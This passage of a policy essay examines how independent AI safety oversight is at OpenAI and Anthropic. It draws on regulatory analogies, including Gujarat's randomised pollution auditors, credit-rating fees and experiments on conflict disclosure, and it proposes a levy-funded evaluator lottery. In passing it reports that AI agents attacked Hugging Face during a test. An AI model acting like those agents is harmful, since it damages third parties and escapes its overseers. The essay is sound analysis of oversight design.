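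This arrangement resembles the AEC's in 1956, when experts gave advice but the decisions were made by people with a programme to advance. It can still lead to precautions that inconvenience the developer. Goryachev reports that OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened security rules, before it had finally determined whether the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. The precautions also indicated to customers how capable Astra might be. OpenAI could go further by publishing the advisory group's recommendations, with dangerous details removed, whenever it releases a model. Congress imposed a similar requirement on the AEC in 1957.

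The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has real power to block model releases. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and the committee became independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has addressed safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting model releases". It also reports that Kolter testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. Critics have little reason to exaggerate the strength of OpenAI's oversight, so this is fairly good evidence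 that the committee's power is real.

But the company's leaders, whom the committee oversees, brief it on safety tests, so it could miss a problem they do not mention, as the FAA did with Boeing. A power to halt releases also comes too late for dangers that arise before release, as in July, when agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The independence of OpenAI's testers is harder to judge. Under the beta version of its framework, a Preparedness team ran evaluations and sent regular reports first to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The team also prepared its recommendations with Policy Research, among others, so testing and policy work were not fully separate. Policy Research isn't necessarily the same as the staff who lobby governments, and OpenAI's public proposals usually appear under the name of Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs. Anthropic demonstrated what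 Mythos Preview could do and promised recommendations on security practices in the same announcement.

Other OpenAI teams, responsible for platform safety, set the company's usage policies, monitor how people use its models and act against violations (OpenAI, 2025). Because the same teams write and enforce the rules, they can fix a bad one quickly, but a team that finds many violations may be documenting the weakness of its own policy.

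Reporting lines alone don't show who can reward or dismiss the testers. Boeing employees could formally represent the FAA while still depending on Boeing for their careers. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October, its testers may reasonably wonder who would protect them if they reported something unwelcome. An annual anonymous survey like the one now required in aviation would be a cheap way to find out whether they feel protected, and would work better if the results went straight to the board's committee.

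Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust is meant to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company, and that a special class of shares lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the company's safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review*, 2026).

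None of these powers lets the trustees veto a release directly. They would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope that the new ones acted in time. So the Trust seems more independent of Anthropic's finances than OpenAI's committee is of OpenAI's management, but the committee can stop a particular model much more quickly.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In the policy, Anthropic also promised a Responsible Scaling Officer. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. An officer or a trust can enforce a commitment only while it is still in the policy, so who can change the policy matters as much as who applies it.

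### Agent protocols at the Linux Foundation

Developers have already given up some control over technical standards for agents. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a tool for building agents. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* says the move will help keep these technologies neutral and open.

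Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* explains that the existing maintainers still make day-to-day decisions about the protocol, while the foundation's governing board handles budgets, membership and new projects. The board also has commercial interests. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects.

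The transfer is still useful, mostly for competition. Competitors that build products on the protocol have less reason to fear that Anthropic will use it against them, and a company that wants to change the protocol's direction has to deal with other members. But a protocol mainly specifies how an agent connects to a tool, while a security standard has to settle whether the agent should have that access, how to monitor the agent and when a developer must shut it down. Companies that compete to sell agents may all prefer lenient answers to those questions, and sitting on the same board wouldn't change that preference.

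The nuclear regulator also started with mostly the same staff, but they had new superiors whose job did not include promoting reactors. By contrast, the protocol's maintainers kept their authority after getting a new host.

### What separation would cost

The most serious objection to separation is that it leaves the safety side with less technical knowledge. The congressional staff who opposed a nuclear split in 1957 had a fair point, because few people then understood reactors. Even fewer people today know how to train and test frontier models. Testers who work beside the researchers hear about odd behaviour early and can ask why it happened, while a separate team might hear about it only in a formal report.

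In 1974, the Senate committee proposed a separately run regulator with its own researchers, who could also use the other agency's laboratories. The committee expected the reorganisation to cost only about $4 million more a year, although the regulator's operating budget would more than double, to $125.4 million. AI developers could similarly give in-house testers access to the models while the board's committee controls the testers' budget, promotions and dismissals. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it, because the testers would still have ties to colleagues and own company shares.

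Separation can also slow a response. Another organisational boundary could make a warning more likely to get lost, as one did inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Aviation now requires direct lines of communication, which are meant to prevent such failures, and a separate safety team could have authority to stop a run immediately and explain its decision afterwards. The team may also delay releases. It exists to do so when it finds a serious danger, but the delays are acceptable only if its warnings are right often enough.

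Secrecy is the hardest objection to judge from outside. Each additional person who can see a model's weights or an unpatched flaw could leak them. But the AEC's record is a reason to be suspicious of this objection. The agency withheld the breeder report from a governor and the cooling tests from its own overseers in Congress, though neither document would have helped an enemy build a bomb. A developer can reasonably restrict who sees its most dangerous material, so its overseers should be few and well vetted. That doesn't justify letting the managers who want to release a model decide what those overseers see.

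## Who chooses and pays the inspector

Giving inspectors a separate chain of command does little if the company they inspect can still choose and pay them. Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA, and OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own outside evaluators. The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the inspector comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

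Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme from the start required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

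Audits were so cheap that the safeguards didn't seem to be working. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

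Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised themselves, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

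Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

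Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where severe penalties were likely, and an honest evaluation of an AI model may likewise achieve little if nobody can act on it.

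The researchers tested all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison over time wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without assignment, plants could still choose a lenient auditor even if a pool paid the fee, and without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. A legislature that copies one part, as Illinois did when it banned fees that depend on an audit's result, shouldn't expect the same effect. Rotating auditors and threatening to withdraw their certification are popular proposals, but Gujarat already did both when nearly a third of readings were false.

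Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard and Poor's made the same switch in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

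When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard and Poor's. After Standard and Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's was rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in bond quality can't explain the rise. Standard and Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

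The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, and a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, which suggests that the higher ratings were more informative. One possible reason is that issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. If so, an AI evaluator sent by a public body might be less biased but also less well informed than one the developer invited, unless the law gave it a right of access.

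Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary experimental evidence that raters lean towards the positions of the investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An insurer that paid for AI evaluations would also prefer a particular result, as would a donor who paid for them and owned shares in a rival developer.

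### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosing a conflict is easier than removing it, and the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, relies heavily on disclosure. But disclosure can make the conflicted party behave worse, as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full figures.

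The participants were 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators learned about this conflict in only one of those two groups.

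| Average (true value of a jar: $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
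| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice itself had risen by $4. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses, whose prices participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394.

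There are two likely explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers profited if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of people complied if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% if the adviser had not. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A legislator reading a published evaluation probably feels little of this pressure.

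The evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased is firmer than the evidence that it harms the people they advise. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one direct replication of the later work, from 2019. The replication counts as a success, but it found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that these experiments made it unrealistically clear who was lying. Cain is defending his own result, but the objection applies well to AI, where an evaluator who calls a risk "low" can almost always defend that as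 an honest judgement and may sincerely believe it.

So METR is right to disclose its ties, but readers shouldn't assume that disclosure corrects for them. Loewenstein and colleagues also report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, as long as both were accurately labeled and the biased advice was clearly biased. For AI, that would mean publishing a second evaluator's results alongside the first's.

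### Proposals for AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

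This would be an improvement because developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the fund's founding members and provide the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a large developer that disliked its evaluation could threaten to leave. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because some developers, including Anthropic, get computing power from other companies' data centres. A compulsory levy on research and training spending would avoid both problems.

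Anthropic's own 2026 proposals include random assignment of evaluators by the government and, in the long term, pooled or government funding. Choosing evaluators by lottery from a published list would also limit the public body's discretion, making it harder for officials to send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company or a hostile one to a critic. This matters because the White House has been bringing CAISI closer to itself.

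New evaluators need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where the work is complex. But evaluators who stay too long may become friends with the developer's staff. A fixed, non-renewable term of perhaps three years would give evaluators time to learn the systems and no reason to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

An evaluator may still hope for a job at the developer being evaluated, which Koivula and Tlaie list as a threat to independence. Banning evaluators from taking such jobs for a year after an evaluation, as California's AB 1405 would have done before the provision was dropped, would help. But it would deter some people from applying to be evaluators, since frontier developers are among the few employers who want their skills. Paying evaluators during the waiting period would reduce that problem.

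### A levy with invented figures

Suppose five developers spend $20 billion, $15 billion, $10 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion a year on research and training. A compulsory levy of 0.2% of that spending would raise $100 million, including $40 million from the largest developer and $2 million from the smallest. If each paid $20 million instead, the smallest would pay 2% of its budget and the largest 0.1%, which is the kind of burden that critics of regulatory capture worry about.

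A public agency collects the money for the evaluations and keeps a list of qualified evaluators. For each of the five developers, it removes evaluators with ties to that company and draws one of the rest at random for a three-year term. Each evaluator receives $12 million a year whatever it finds, so the total cost is $60 million a year.

A second organisation, which never holds one of these assignments, checks the results by repeating some of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. Each test has a 20% chance of being repeated, and the evaluator doesn't know in advance which ones will be. The repeat tests cost $15 million. Another $5 million pays for accuracy bonuses, and the last $20 million covers the agency's staff, secure computers and a reserve.

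Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests and softens five of the results to please the developer. Doing so earns it no extra fee or contract renewal. The chance that the second organisation repeats at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could still offer a bribe or hint at a future job, but the offer would have to outweigh that risk.

### Few evaluators and no fixed yardstick

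Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, and more volunteered for the new rules than the researchers needed. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate frontier models, and far fewer have experts in a particular danger such as biological weapons. After the agency removed those with ties to a developer, one or two might be left for the lottery. Steady funding could increase the number of evaluators, since the higher fee in Gujarat probably helped to attract volunteers, but training people would take years. Until then, the agency might have to accept evaluators with weaker ties and have someone with no ties check their work.

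The small number of developers causes other problems. In the example, one company supplies 40% of the money, so it would have considerable influence if it could withhold payment or sit on the fund's board. The same few companies would also deal with the same few evaluators and re-testers for years, which increases the risk of the collusion that Duflo and colleagues feared. Five developers are too few for a trial like Gujarat's, but an agency could still learn something by letting developers choose the evaluators for some models, assigning evaluators at random for others, and comparing how often re-tests contradict each group's findings.

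Measurement is probably the hardest problem. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, against a legal limit. A hacking test on an AI model can give different results each time it is run, as AISI's simulated attacks did. Anyone repeating the test would also need to use the same software around the model and the same amount of computing power.

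Even modest randomness in test results would weaken the levy's safeguards. Suppose a re-test contradicts a softened result 60% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. An honest evaluator with 50 tests would then face one contradiction a year on average, and one who softened five results would face 1.5. An agency could not fairly dismiss anyone over that difference. It would learn more from the direction of the errors, because honest mistakes should fall on both sides while softened results all favour the developer. Gujarat's bonus formula applied this idea by averaging the differences between readings, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. But an agency might need several years of results to see a pattern.

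Some of the most important findings aren't test scores, and there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. An agency could give a second team the same records and have it write its own estimate before seeing the first team's. If the two estimates differed, the public would learn how much they depended on the evaluator's judgement, but not which team was right.
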